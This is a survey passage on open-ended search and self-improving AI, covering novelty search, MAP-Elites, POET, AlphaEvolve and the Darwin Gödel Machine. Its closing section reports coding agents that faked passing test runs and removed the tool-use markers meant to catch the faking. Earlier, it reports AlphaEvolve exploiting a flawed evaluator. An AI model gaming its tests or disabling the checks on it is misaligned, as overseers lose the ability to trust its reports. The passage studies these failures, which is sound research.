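A goal can lead a search astray. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around a person's fingers when they pull. The way out is to push the fingers together first, so a search that rewarded only pulling them apart would never escape. Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones:

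1. The experimenter decides how to describe a candidate's behaviour in numbers and how to measure the distance between two behaviours.
2. The program tests each candidate and records its behaviour.
3. It scores the candidate by its average distance from the *k* most similar behaviours, both in the current population and in an archive of candidates that were unusually novel when they first appeared.
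4. The candidates with the highest scores reproduce, with mutations.
5. Any candidate that scores above a threshold joins the archive, so the search gains little by going back to old behaviours.

The score of candidate *x* is ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) ∑ dist(*x*, μᵢ), where μ₁ to μₖ are its *k* nearest neighbours. Suppose robots move along a corridor and their behaviour is defined only by where they stop. Earlier robots stopped at 2, 3 and 4 metres, *k* is 2, and dist is the squared distance. A robot that stops at 3.5 metres scores (0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.25, while one that stops at 9 metres scores (25 + 36) ÷ 2 = 30.5. The second robot therefore reproduces instead of the first, even if the goal is at 3.6 metres.

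Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots in mazes, using evolution to design the neural network that steered each robot. In the ordinary version, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the goal. In the novelty version, it scored higher the farther it finished from where other robots had finished. A third version chose parents at random. The hard maze had dead ends near the goal, so a robot had to move away from the goal before it could reach it.

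| Maze | Runs per method | Solved by novelty | Solved by closeness to the goal | Solved by random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 39 | 3 | 4 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 100 | 5 | 2 | not tested |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than choosing parents at random. Later experiments showed the same pattern. In the most deceptive maze in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), novelty search succeeded in 48 of 100 runs, while search using the ordinary objective succeeded in none.

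The last row of the table shows that novelty search depends on the maze's outer walls. In a closed maze, a robot can reach new places only by learning to get around walls. If the outer walls are removed, it can keep finishing in new places outside the maze without learning anything useful.

Novelty search does not use the goal to choose parents, but a person still has to choose how to measure behaviour, and that choice affects how well the search works. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, because robots in quite different places could be the same distance from it. The measure did not have to be exactly right, though, since the search still worked well when they recorded 200 points along each robot's path instead of one.

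### Keeping the best of every kind

Novelty search does not reward improving a behaviour it has already found. Quality-diversity methods look for many kinds of candidate and a good one of each kind. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes a well-known example, MAP-Elites.

The user chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features, such as its height and weight. The program then divides the possible heights and weights into a grid, and each cell stores the fastest robot found so far of that height and weight. At each step, the program picks a stored robot at random, mutates it and measures the result. The new robot goes into the cell that matches its height and weight if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot, so heavy robots never compete with light ones.

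In one experiment, Mouret and Clune evolved simulated robots made of small cubes of muscle, soft tissue and a stiff material like bone. MAP-Elites sorted the robots on a grid by how much of their body was bone and how much of the available space they took up. It filled far more of the grid than two other evolutionary algorithms did, with designs that ranged from fast, flexible robots to slow ones with heavy shells. Its fastest robot was not significantly faster than theirs. These results were preliminary, with five to eight finished runs per method.

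In another experiment, on neural networks that recognised patterns, MAP-Elites also found a better single solution than an algorithm that selected only for performance. Some of the best networks had ancestors from distant parts of the grid. An ordinary search would probably have discarded those ancestors for performing poorly.

With MAP-Elites, people choose the performance measure and the features, and the grid never gains a new kind of cell. Mouret and Clune therefore conclude that the method cannot be open-ended.

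### Evolving the problems too

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, made the problems evolve along with the solutions. POET keeps up to 20 obstacle courses, each paired with a neural network that controls a two-legged walker. It starts with flat ground and an untrained network, and then repeats three steps:

1. *Mutation:* POET alters courses on which the walkers already do well, for example by widening a gap. It keeps a new course only if a walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, so that the course is neither hopeless nor trivial, and it prefers courses unlike the existing ones.
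2. *Training:* An evolution strategy improves each network on its own course.
3. *Transfer:* From time to time, POET tries every network on the other courses. If a visiting network does better than the resident one, it takes over.

A walker solves a course if it reaches the end with a score of at least 230. Wang and colleagues tested whether POET's roundabout method was necessary by training new networks directly on individual courses that POET had created and solved. The best scores in five attempts were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on a course with high stumps. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the obstacles because falling lost them 100 points.

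The team also tried training a network on a series of steadily harder courses leading to the target. With as much computing as POET, this often worked for the easier targets but fell well short on the hardest ones. These comparisons favour POET somewhat, since it had already solved every target course. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee that it will solve a course somebody else has chosen.

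In one case, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along on its knees. Its offspring, on a course with small stumps, eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then transferred the upright walker back to the flat course, where it scored 349 after further training, compared with 309 for the kneeling one. Without transfer, POET solved none of the courses in the most difficult category.

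POET generated its own courses, but people had decided what a course could contain. They supplied the simulator, the walker's body, the scoring rule and the limits of 50 and 300. They also chose the types of obstacle (stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground) and set a maximum size for each. POET could combine these in many ways, but its mutations could not add a new type of obstacle, such as a river or a door.

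### Choosing from 25 billion tasks

AdA, the program whose progress slowed after about a month, had a much larger range of tasks. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) built each task from a world (a layout of terrain and objects) and a game (a goal and some rules). One rule might be that when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, a purple cube replaces them both. AdA may not know the rules in advance, so it has to experiment. Combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games gave 25 billion tasks.

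Most of these tasks would have taught AdA little because they were too easy or too hard, so the team tried two automatic methods of choosing among them. The first compared AdA's scores on a task with those of a player that did nothing, and used the task only if the scores met certain conditions. The second estimated how far AdA fell short of the best possible result on each task and kept an archive of the tasks with the largest estimated shortfall. Both worked much better than choosing tasks at random, and the second worked best. The chosen tasks became more complex as AdA improved, although neither method selected for complexity directly.

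The team then compared AdA with human players on 30 new tasks written by hand. Both improved with repeated attempts, at similar rates. AdA did so with its weights fixed, using only its memory of earlier attempts. But it failed a task that human players managed, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in its training world. Automatically picking the most useful tasks from a pool cannot make up for a kind of task that the pool hardly contains.

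### Asking a language model what is interesting

A program that selects tasks only by difficulty may practise endless variations of something pointless, such as carrying a cube to a thousand slightly different spots. People avoid this because they have a sense of what is interesting, which nobody has managed to express as a formula. *OMNI* (2023) proposes using a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, since a model trained on large amounts of human writing has picked up some of that sense.

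*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) also has the model write new tasks as program code, so the tasks do not have to come from a fixed list of obstacles or rules. The model starts from a few related tasks in an archive. After it writes a new one, a second step finds the most similar archived tasks and asks a model whether the new task is interesting by comparison. The paper likens this to a researcher checking the literature to see whether an idea is new.

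The model judges each task, but its judgement comes from people, through the text it was trained on and the prompt that tells it what to look for. In terms of the six contributions, people supply material that replaces their own judgement. One risk is that the model will reject tasks that most people would find dull but that would have led to something useful.

### Language models that write their own training problems

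In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a similar idea to train a language model. As the proposer, the model writes a short Python program and an input for it, and the computer runs the program to get the output. As the solver, the same model has to work out whichever of the program, input or output is missing.

Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 1, so that an input of 3 gives an output of 7. The solver might get the program and the input and have to predict the output. It might get the program and the output and have to find an input that produces it. Or it might get several inputs and outputs and have to write the program. Python checks the answer in each case, so neither a person nor the model has to supply the correct answer beforehand.

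The solver earns a reward for each correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on *s*, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

- if *s* is 0 or 1, the reward is 0;
- otherwise, the reward is 1 − *s*.

The proposer earns 0.875 for a problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, 0.5 for one that it gets right four times, and nothing for one that it always or never solves. Like POET's limits of 50 and 300, this rule discourages problems that are too easy or too hard. R-Zero, a related system, keeps only problems whose success rate falls within a range that its designers set by hand, according to *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026).

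Zhao and colleagues tested the method on several models. The average score of a coding model with 7 billion weights rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests, although it had practised only on coding problems it had generated itself. Its overall average of 50.4 was 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model's, which had trained on 57,000 problems from a human-curated collection.

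The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle describes only the last stage of training. The model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code. Larger models also gained more, with increases of 5.7 points for 3 billion weights, 10.2 for 7 billion and 13.2 for 14 billion. This suggests that the method works best when the model has more to build on.

A more serious problem is that language models trained in this way tend to stop improving before long, as *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports. When the proposer's reward depends only on the solver's success rate, the proposer drifts towards needlessly complicated problems that are no use for learning. The formula above shows why, since it gives the highest reward to problems that the solver nearly always gets wrong, whether they require a new idea or just contain many unnecessary steps. *Recursive Self-Improvement in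 AI* (2026), a survey, describes collapse as the default outcome when a system fails to filter its training problems or its rewards lose their connection to reality.

One remedy is to give the proposer a better target. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the proposer for problems that would push the solver's weights in the same direction as training on a set of reference problems. In its coding experiments, the reference problems came from outside the system and had known solutions. This should discourage pointless complexity, but whoever picks the reference problems decides what counts as progress, so the system again depends on a goal set from outside.

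In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) look for a remedy that relies less on a target. They treat theorems as points in a network, with related theorems linked. They prove that if the network is well connected, a system that moves from known theorems to neighbouring ones can make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. To avoid artificially complex theorems, they propose making the collection as diverse as possible. Their result depends on assumptions about the network and the prover, and the number of theorems can grow without the number of important ones growing too.

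These systems check answers in different ways depending on the subject. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the proposer writes an optimisation problem as a formula, a program and a story. The solver receives only the story and has to reconstruct the other two, which outside software can verify. The system drops any problem that the solver gets right in all of its eight attempts or in none. Medicine has no equivalent of running a program to check an answer, so *MedZERO* (2026) has one model write medical questions and another answer them using stored knowledge and, optionally, a web search. It keeps its own unverified claims separate from a curated store of facts. Such a system can invent new questions, but it relies much more on existing human knowledge than Absolute Zero does.

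### Whether novelty can be an objective

Eric Holloway, who has worked with Robert Marks on the limits of evolutionary algorithms, argues that all such methods need people. In a 2020 Mind Matters article, he claims that algorithms cannot generate endless novelty. Programs that pursue a fixed objective tend to find quick hacks instead of fundamental insights, and he thinks making novelty the objective cannot solve this, because of the halting problem and Kolmogorov complexity.

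The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity. No program can calculate this length for all data. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing that no shorter one will ever produce the same data, and some of the shorter ones may still be running. Turing proved that no general method can solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether a program will ever stop. Holloway and Marks used related mathematics to prove that no algorithm can detect unlimited novelty.

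A process can produce something that no algorithm can detect. For example, a program that prints every possible string of digits, starting with the shortest, must eventually print strings above any given level of complexity, because only a finite number of strings fall below it. No algorithm could identify all of the strings above that level. The limits on measuring complexity therefore do not prevent a program from producing it. Most of these strings would be worthless, however, so the example doesn't show that a machine can produce endless *useful* novelty.

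*The limits of decidable states on open-ended evolution and emergence* uses similar mathematics to reach almost the opposite conclusion. It argues that an open-ended system must be undecidable, which roughly means that no general method can settle every question about what it will do. If so, an open-ended system can be expected to have the limits that Holloway cites, and they are not evidence that such a system is impossible.

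Novelty search uses a simple distance between behaviours rather than Kolmogorov complexity, and this was enough to solve the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs. But a search may find easy ways to score well on such a measure, as the robots did once they could leave the maze. Holloway's case is stronger where it rests on experience. O'Reilly's *Open-endedness* likewise reports that even evolutionary algorithms designed to produce variety "run out of steam pretty fast", and the language models that stop learning from their own problems fit the same pattern.

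Holloway concludes that people must stay involved, because they are the only known source of fundamental insights. In support, the article cites an experiment by Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley in which novelty search found solutions significantly faster with human guidance than without it. This is good evidence that people can help, but the unaided search found solutions too. No one has shown that people can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, either. Scientists usually judge whether a result is new by comparing it with the results they know, and a program can make the same kind of rough comparison with its archive.

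## Evolution that uses language models to propose changes

Random changes ruin most programs written in ordinary languages, which is why Thomas Ray designed a special one for Tierra. In Python, for example, deleting one bracket can stop a program from running. Many improvements also need several changes at once. If five corrections each have a one in a hundred chance of happening at random, all five will happen together about once in ten billion attempts.

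A language model can make such changes together because it has learned from code people wrote. In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Lehman, Jain and colleagues used a model trained on programmers' edits and the short messages that described them. Given a program and a message asking for, say, a small change, the model writes a suitable edit.

The team compared the language model with random mutation on a function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. They put in up to five bugs: four wrong variable names and a three in place of the two. Random mutation never fixed all five in a single edit in 100,000 trials, but the language model sometimes did. Wrong variable names are a common human mistake, so the test suited a model that had learned from human corrections.

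The rest of the method was ordinary evolution. The system took a program from an archive, used the model to generate a variant, ran it, scored it and stored it if it was good enough. Using MAP-Elites and one mediocre handwritten example, it produced hundreds of thousands of working Python programs that build walking robots for a simulated world called Sodarace. The model's original training data included no Sodarace robots.

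### FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to unsolved problems in mathematics, including the cap set problem. The problem uses a grid in which every coordinate has three possible values. A cap set is a collection of points in this grid with no three in a line, where lines may wrap around the edges. On a 3-by-3 grid, the largest cap set has four points. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and nobody knew the size of the largest cap set.

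People wrote most of the program, which adds points one at a time, always choosing the highest-priority point that does not complete a line. The system, FunSearch, evolved only the function that sets the priorities, which at first gave every point the same priority. Each prompt gave a language model with fixed weights two earlier versions of the function, the worse one first, followed by the header of a third version for the model to write. FunSearch kept several separate populations of programs and periodically replaced the worst half of the populations with copies of good programs from the others.

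After about a million samples from the model, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. The researchers could also read the evolved code. On a related problem, they noticed that the code treated some coordinates symmetrically and used this symmetry to find better results.

### How AlphaEvolve works

FunSearch could change 10 to 20 lines of code. Its successor at Google DeepMind, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*, can change hundreds of lines across a whole file, and it needs thousands of samples instead of millions. It works as follows:

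1. *Setup:* A person writes an evaluator that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. The person also supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, marks the parts that may change, and can add advice or research papers.
2. *Prompt:* AlphaEvolve picks a parent from its archive, along with other programs as inspiration. It puts their code and scores into a prompt that asks for an improvement.
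3. *Proposal:* A language model replies with lines to find in the parent and lines to put in their place. A fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, supplies many ideas, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies occasional better ones.
4. *Test:* The evaluator can try the new program on small, easy cases first and go on to expensive ones only if it does well. Another model can grade qualities that are hard to express in code, such as simplicity.
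5. *Storage:* The program goes into the archive with its scores. The archive combines ideas from MAP-Elites with separate populations like FunSearch's, so that different kinds of program survive.

The instructions in the prompt can evolve too, since the model can suggest new wording for them.

For many mathematical problems, the candidates are programs that search for a solution. Each gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. One slow call to the language model can then lead to millions of trials that each take little compute. Programs that make large gains tend to do best early in a run, and those that make fine adjustments do best later.

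### Records and savings

Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices (square grids of numbers) by the school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using his method twice gives 49 for the 4-by-4 case. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and works for complex numbers, which extend ordinary numbers with the square root of −1. When applied repeatedly to blocks of two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, this method needs about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

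| Problem | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 matrix times 4×4, complex numbers | 49 multiplications | 48 |
| 3×4 matrix times 4×7 | 66 multiplications | 63 |
| 4×5 matrix times 5×6 | 93 multiplications | 90 |
| 5×5 matrix times 5×5 | 93 multiplications | 93 |
| Equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 |

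The 4-by-4 record has some qualifications. Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but nobody could apply them to blocks in this way. An earlier AI system had found a method with 47 multiplications for arithmetic that uses only zero and one. Other researchers later found a method with 48 that doesn't use complex numbers. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* sets the next challenge of finding a method with 47 or fewer multiplications for complex numbers.

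Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Many of the improvements were tiny, as with the overlap problem, but some of the matched results may already be the best possible.

At Google, AlphaEvolve produced a short formula for deciding which machine in a data centre should take each job. The formula recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity that would otherwise sit idle. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up the large matrix multiplications used in training Gemini. The multiplication code ran 23% faster on average than it did with the engineers' own rule, and this cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Gemini had helped to speed up its own training, though people chose the task and put the result to use.

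Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports further results, including a chip circuit, quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones, and a rule for managing stored data that took two days to find instead of months. The system also raised the share of electricity-grid problems for which a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. The company selected these successes, so they give little idea of how often the method fails.

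### The 67 problems

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, extended the earlier list to 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and also reported failures. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve made small improvements on 23 of the problems, matched the best known result on 36 and fell short on the other eight.

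It did best when a slightly better solution earned a slightly better score. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch, the obvious evaluator counts the pairs that touch. An evaluator based on the distances between the cylinders worked better, because it also rewarded near misses. Avida's rewards for simpler functions helped EQU evolve for a similar reason.

Expert advice made a large difference to AlphaEvolve's results. One problem is to find a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to *n*. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} does this for *n* = 6. Mathematicians judge such a set by the square of its size divided by *n*, here 16 ÷ 6 ≈ 2.67, and lower is better. The record was 2.6571, and AlphaEvolve could not beat it without help. After the team gave it code for a known construction, it reached 2.6390.

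In another case, the hint gave a known result but no method. The task was to find a small set of points with a certain property in a plane of *q*² points. At first, AlphaEvolve's sets left out only about *q* log *q* points. After the team told it that a set could leave out about *q*^1.5, it soon found sets that left out roughly that many, and it eventually matched the known result in several ways.

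AlphaEvolve also exploited faulty evaluators. In the first problem the team tried, the evaluator approximated areas under curves numerically. AlphaEvolve proposed extremely jagged curves for which the approximation failed, and these received impossibly high scores. The team later preferred to restrict candidates to simple step-shaped curves. As with the evolved aircraft brakes, selection had rewarded candidates that exploited a flaw in the test, and people had to recognise the flaw.

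The team usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have needed a few months to get any one of the results, while his team took a day or two, often on problems outside its own fields. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards led to valid solutions. Learning how to state a kind of problem can take much longer than setting up the next one like it, which may take hours.

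### Cheaper and more open systems

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes a publicly available program designed to need fewer samples. It rejects proposals too similar to earlier ones and learns which of several language models to ask. Sakana AI, the company behind it, says the program solved complex optimisation problems with only 150 samples. The program also evolved a new rule for sharing work among the parts of a language model during training. FunSearch used a million samples, but on different problems and with a weaker model, so the difference in sample counts does not measure the improvement in the search method alone.

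*CodeEvolve* (2025) showed that such results do not require a company's private models. Using models anyone can download, it matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. With equal budgets, it did better than ShinkaEvolve and another open system, OpenEvolve, on six of nine problems.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that evolves optimisation programs that include a neural network and learn from experience. Starting from a naive template, the system produced programs that beat the best human-designed ones in three areas. People still chose the test problems and the scoring rule.

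### Human text and selection

These systems depend on people in a way that Tierra did not. Tierra's mutations were random bit flips, but AlphaEvolve's come from a model trained on a vast amount of human writing, from which it largely learned which changes are promising. One can conclude that the dependence on people has deepened, but one can also regard the text as a starting stock, like the genes of the first animals in a breeding programme, from which selection then produces something new.

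If the changes a language model proposes already tend towards improvement, selection explains less of the result, a point Godfrey-Smith makes about evolution. Researchers can test how much the model and selection each contribute by weakening or removing one of them.

| Change to the system | Task | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random mutation instead of a language model | fixing five bugs at once | no success in 100,000 trials |
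| Language model always given the original program | matrix multiplication; touching spheres | much worse than full AlphaEvolve |
| Only a small language model | matrix multiplication | worse than full AlphaEvolve |
| Cheap model instead of an expensive one | an inequality about overlapping curves | about twice as many calls, but a new record for a few dollars |
| Cheap model instead of an expensive one | point sets in a plane of *q*² points | never found the most elaborate sets |

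The second row is the best evidence that selection matters. The model had the same knowledge in both versions, but it made much less progress without earlier results to build on. A stronger model also helps, especially on harder problems, although Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that FunSearch's results depended little on which model they used. Georgiev and colleagues found that adding a cheap model sometimes beat using only expensive ones, perhaps because its worse suggestions were more varied.

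Search without a language model can be competitive too. On one inequality, two mathematicians used standard numerical methods to reach 0.9016, beating AlphaEvolve's first record of 0.8962. Georgiev and colleagues then ran AlphaEvolve for longer, and it reached 0.961 with a refined version of the same general approach.

A language model tends to repeat itself when nothing selects among its changes. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models mutate small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a program structure that had already appeared, often changing only a detail such as "left" to "right". Random mutation did not converge this way, though the experiment did not test whether the programs were useful. Models trained on human text therefore seem to propose better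 changes but from a narrower range, which is why many of these systems deliberately preserve variety.

Selection does not completely eliminate the repetition. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four systems, including ShinkaEvolve. About 30% of the lines that the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same line of descent. The team also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and adjusted only their numerical settings with a standard method, using 24 tests each. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the run's final result. Much of the later evolution was therefore fine-tuning that needed no language model.

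The same study found that changes that brought in outside software were the most likely to raise a score. This supports the view that the systems draw heavily on human work, though there were only 104 such changes and the automatic labels for them were unreliable.

Still, nobody had published a 512-point cap set, or a 48-multiplication method for complex matrices that also works on blocks of larger ones, so the models could not have copied them. But such discoveries are often close to known work. Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve excels at finding the right combination of standard ideas and is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. They were judging one system in 2025, before other AI systems proved several famous conjectures in 2026.

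The evidence therefore supports both claims, that these systems depend heavily on their training text and that selection can produce results that are not in it. Those results can also become training data. Lehman and colleagues used their evolved robots to train a new model, which learned to design a suitable walker for a given terrain. Evolution had produced all of the examples except one, a mediocre robot that people supplied.

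## Programs that rewrite themselves

AlphaEvolve mostly improves programs that people want for purposes other than self-improvement. Several newer systems edit their own code, test the result, and let the edited version make the next edit. Their designers often call this recursive self-improvement, but that term implies more than a program changing itself and then scoring higher.

### Three kinds of change

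A system can get better at a task, change its own code, or get better at making such changes. The checkers program that learned to beat its programmer got better at a task, but it kept the learning method he had given it. Programs in the BFF soup constantly rewrite themselves and one another without getting better at anything except copying. A system could also rewrite the part of itself that makes the changes and become worse at making them.

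In the 2000s, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defined recursive self-improvement as expanding a system's capacity to improve and not just its performance, according to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026). This distinction matters for whether improvement could go on without end. A program with a fixed ability to improve itself can find only the changes that ability allows, while one that gets better at improving itself may find changes it would have missed before.

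EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, could edit its own rules of thumb for solving problems. But it relied heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026).

A rising score does not show whether a program is getting better at improving itself. Suppose a program raises its score from 20 to 40 in one round of changes and from 40 to 50 in the next. It may have become worse at improving itself, or it may have become better while the remaining improvements got harder to find. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a "swap test" that can distinguish these cases. The researcher gives the earlier and later versions the same starting program and the same budget, then compares the results. If the earlier version again raises the score to 40 and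 the later one raises it to 48, the later version is better at making improvements.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the strictest design for a self-improving program. The program may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change is useful. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves.

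The machine begins with a program for its task and a set of axioms, which are statements it takes as given. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial code and whatever its designers know about its surroundings. They also define its goal as a quantity to increase, such as the total reward it expects to collect. The user can choose any such goal, according to Schmidhuber's essay *2006* (2007). Part of the program, the proof searcher, then looks for new code and a proof that switching to it would serve the goal better. When it finds both, the machine switches. The new code may replace the proof searcher too, so the machine can also improve how it looks for improvements.

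The searcher must prove that switching to the new code now is better than searching for longer, not just that the new code is better than the old. If it finds a change that would double the machine's speed, for example, a longer search might find one that would quadruple it. Schmidhuber concludes that every change the machine makes is the best possible one, rather than a small gain that blocks a larger one.

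"Best" here means best according to the axioms and goal that people supply. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) adds that proving a change useful is different from proving that the machine can now solve problems that no program with its resources could solve before.

The design has remained impractical. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains why with the example of a coding agent that gets a new tool for running tests. The tool may help the agent in one set-up and confuse it in another, depending on the task and on how developers trained the language model. A proof that the tool helps would need axioms describing how a model with billions of weights will use it on software the model has never seen. Nobody has such axioms, and a better theorem prover would not supply them.

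Schmidhuber remarks in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) that if no provably useful change exists, people will not find one either. This is true of changes that come with a proof, but engineers adopt many useful changes without proving that they are useful, and evolution works without proofs.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

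Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine or DGM, evolves coding agents. Each agent consists of a frozen language model and the code around it, or *scaffold*, which contains its instructions, its tools and the order in which it does things. The agents can edit the scaffold but not the model. The DGM repeats these steps:

1. *Archive:* The system stores every agent that can still edit code. At first the archive holds one simple agent that people wrote, with a tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files.
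2. *Choice of parent:* The system picks a parent at random, favouring agents that score well and have few working offspring.
3. *Self-edit:* A separate language model reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and suggests one general improvement. The parent then makes this change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. *Benchmark test:* The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, and goes on to more if it does well enough. The system discards it if it can no longer edit code, and otherwise adds it to the archive.

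An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to *s*/(1 + *n*), where *n* is its number of working offspring and *s* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) rises with *α*, the share of tasks it solves. Suppose the archive holds two agents. One solves half the tasks and has four working offspring, so *s* is 0.5 and its weight is 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.10. The other solves 30% and has no offspring, so *s* and its weight are both about 0.12. The weaker agent therefore has a 54% chance of becoming the next parent. Every agent that still fails some tasks has some chance of being chosen, much as every stored design does in MAP-Elites.

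The team ran the DGM for 80 iterations, each producing one new agent. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from Python software projects, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks it attempted, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The changes resemble those a human programmer might make. The agents gained a tool that replaces a particular passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file. They also began to make several attempts at a task and use a language model to pick the best. The best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents.

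Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which mattered. The Polyglot scores in this comparison come from a subset of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive; always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
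| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without an archive, the system made almost no progress, because one bad edit could spoil everything that came after it. When the first agent made every change, the score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points, even though the agent making the changes could not improve. So nearly two thirds of the DGM's 30-point gain did not require agents to get better at making changes. The other 11 points are evidence that they did get better. In the full DGM, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every change.

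The full DGM cost about $22,000 to run on SWE-bench, while the weaker versions cost about $10,000 each, so some of its advantage may come from extra computing. The main SWE-bench result comes from a single run. Three runs on Polyglot gave similar scores, averaging 40.7%.

Some of the improvements also helped other language models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used during evolution, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%. But when the team changed the model on Polyglot, the evolved agent's advantage shrank to little more than one percentage point. This can happen when a scaffold makes up for weaknesses that the new model doesn't have.

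Later systems have scored much higher, partly because people gave them better models. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) let agents from different branches of the archive share what they had tried. Their system reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, against 56.7% for a system modelled on the DGM and 71.8% for a leading human-designed scaffold. The team switched both evolving systems to a stronger language model for the last third of their runs, which probably accounts for some of the rise in both scores but cannot explain the gap between them.

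### The agent that gamed its score

Zhang and colleagues also used the DGM on a problem they had noticed in the agents. The language model sometimes wrote an imaginary test run, with passing results, instead of running the tests. To detect this, the team relied on markers that the agent's code added to its records whenever it really used a tool. If a marker appeared in text the model had written itself, the model was imitating a record of tool use.

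One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by reducing the problem. Another reached a perfect 2 after two rounds of changes in its line of descent, by removing the code that added the markers, so the model could still invent test results without the check detecting them. The instructions had told the agents not to change the markers, and the team had hidden the checking code from them because this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see it.

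This is the same kind of failure as the evolved aircraft brakes, but more dangerous in a system that edits itself, because a change that defeats the test can pass to all of an agent's descendants. Keeping the evaluator outside the editable code does not fully solve the problem. Here the agent could not reach the checking code, but it could alter the records that code depended on.

### Good agents and good ancestors

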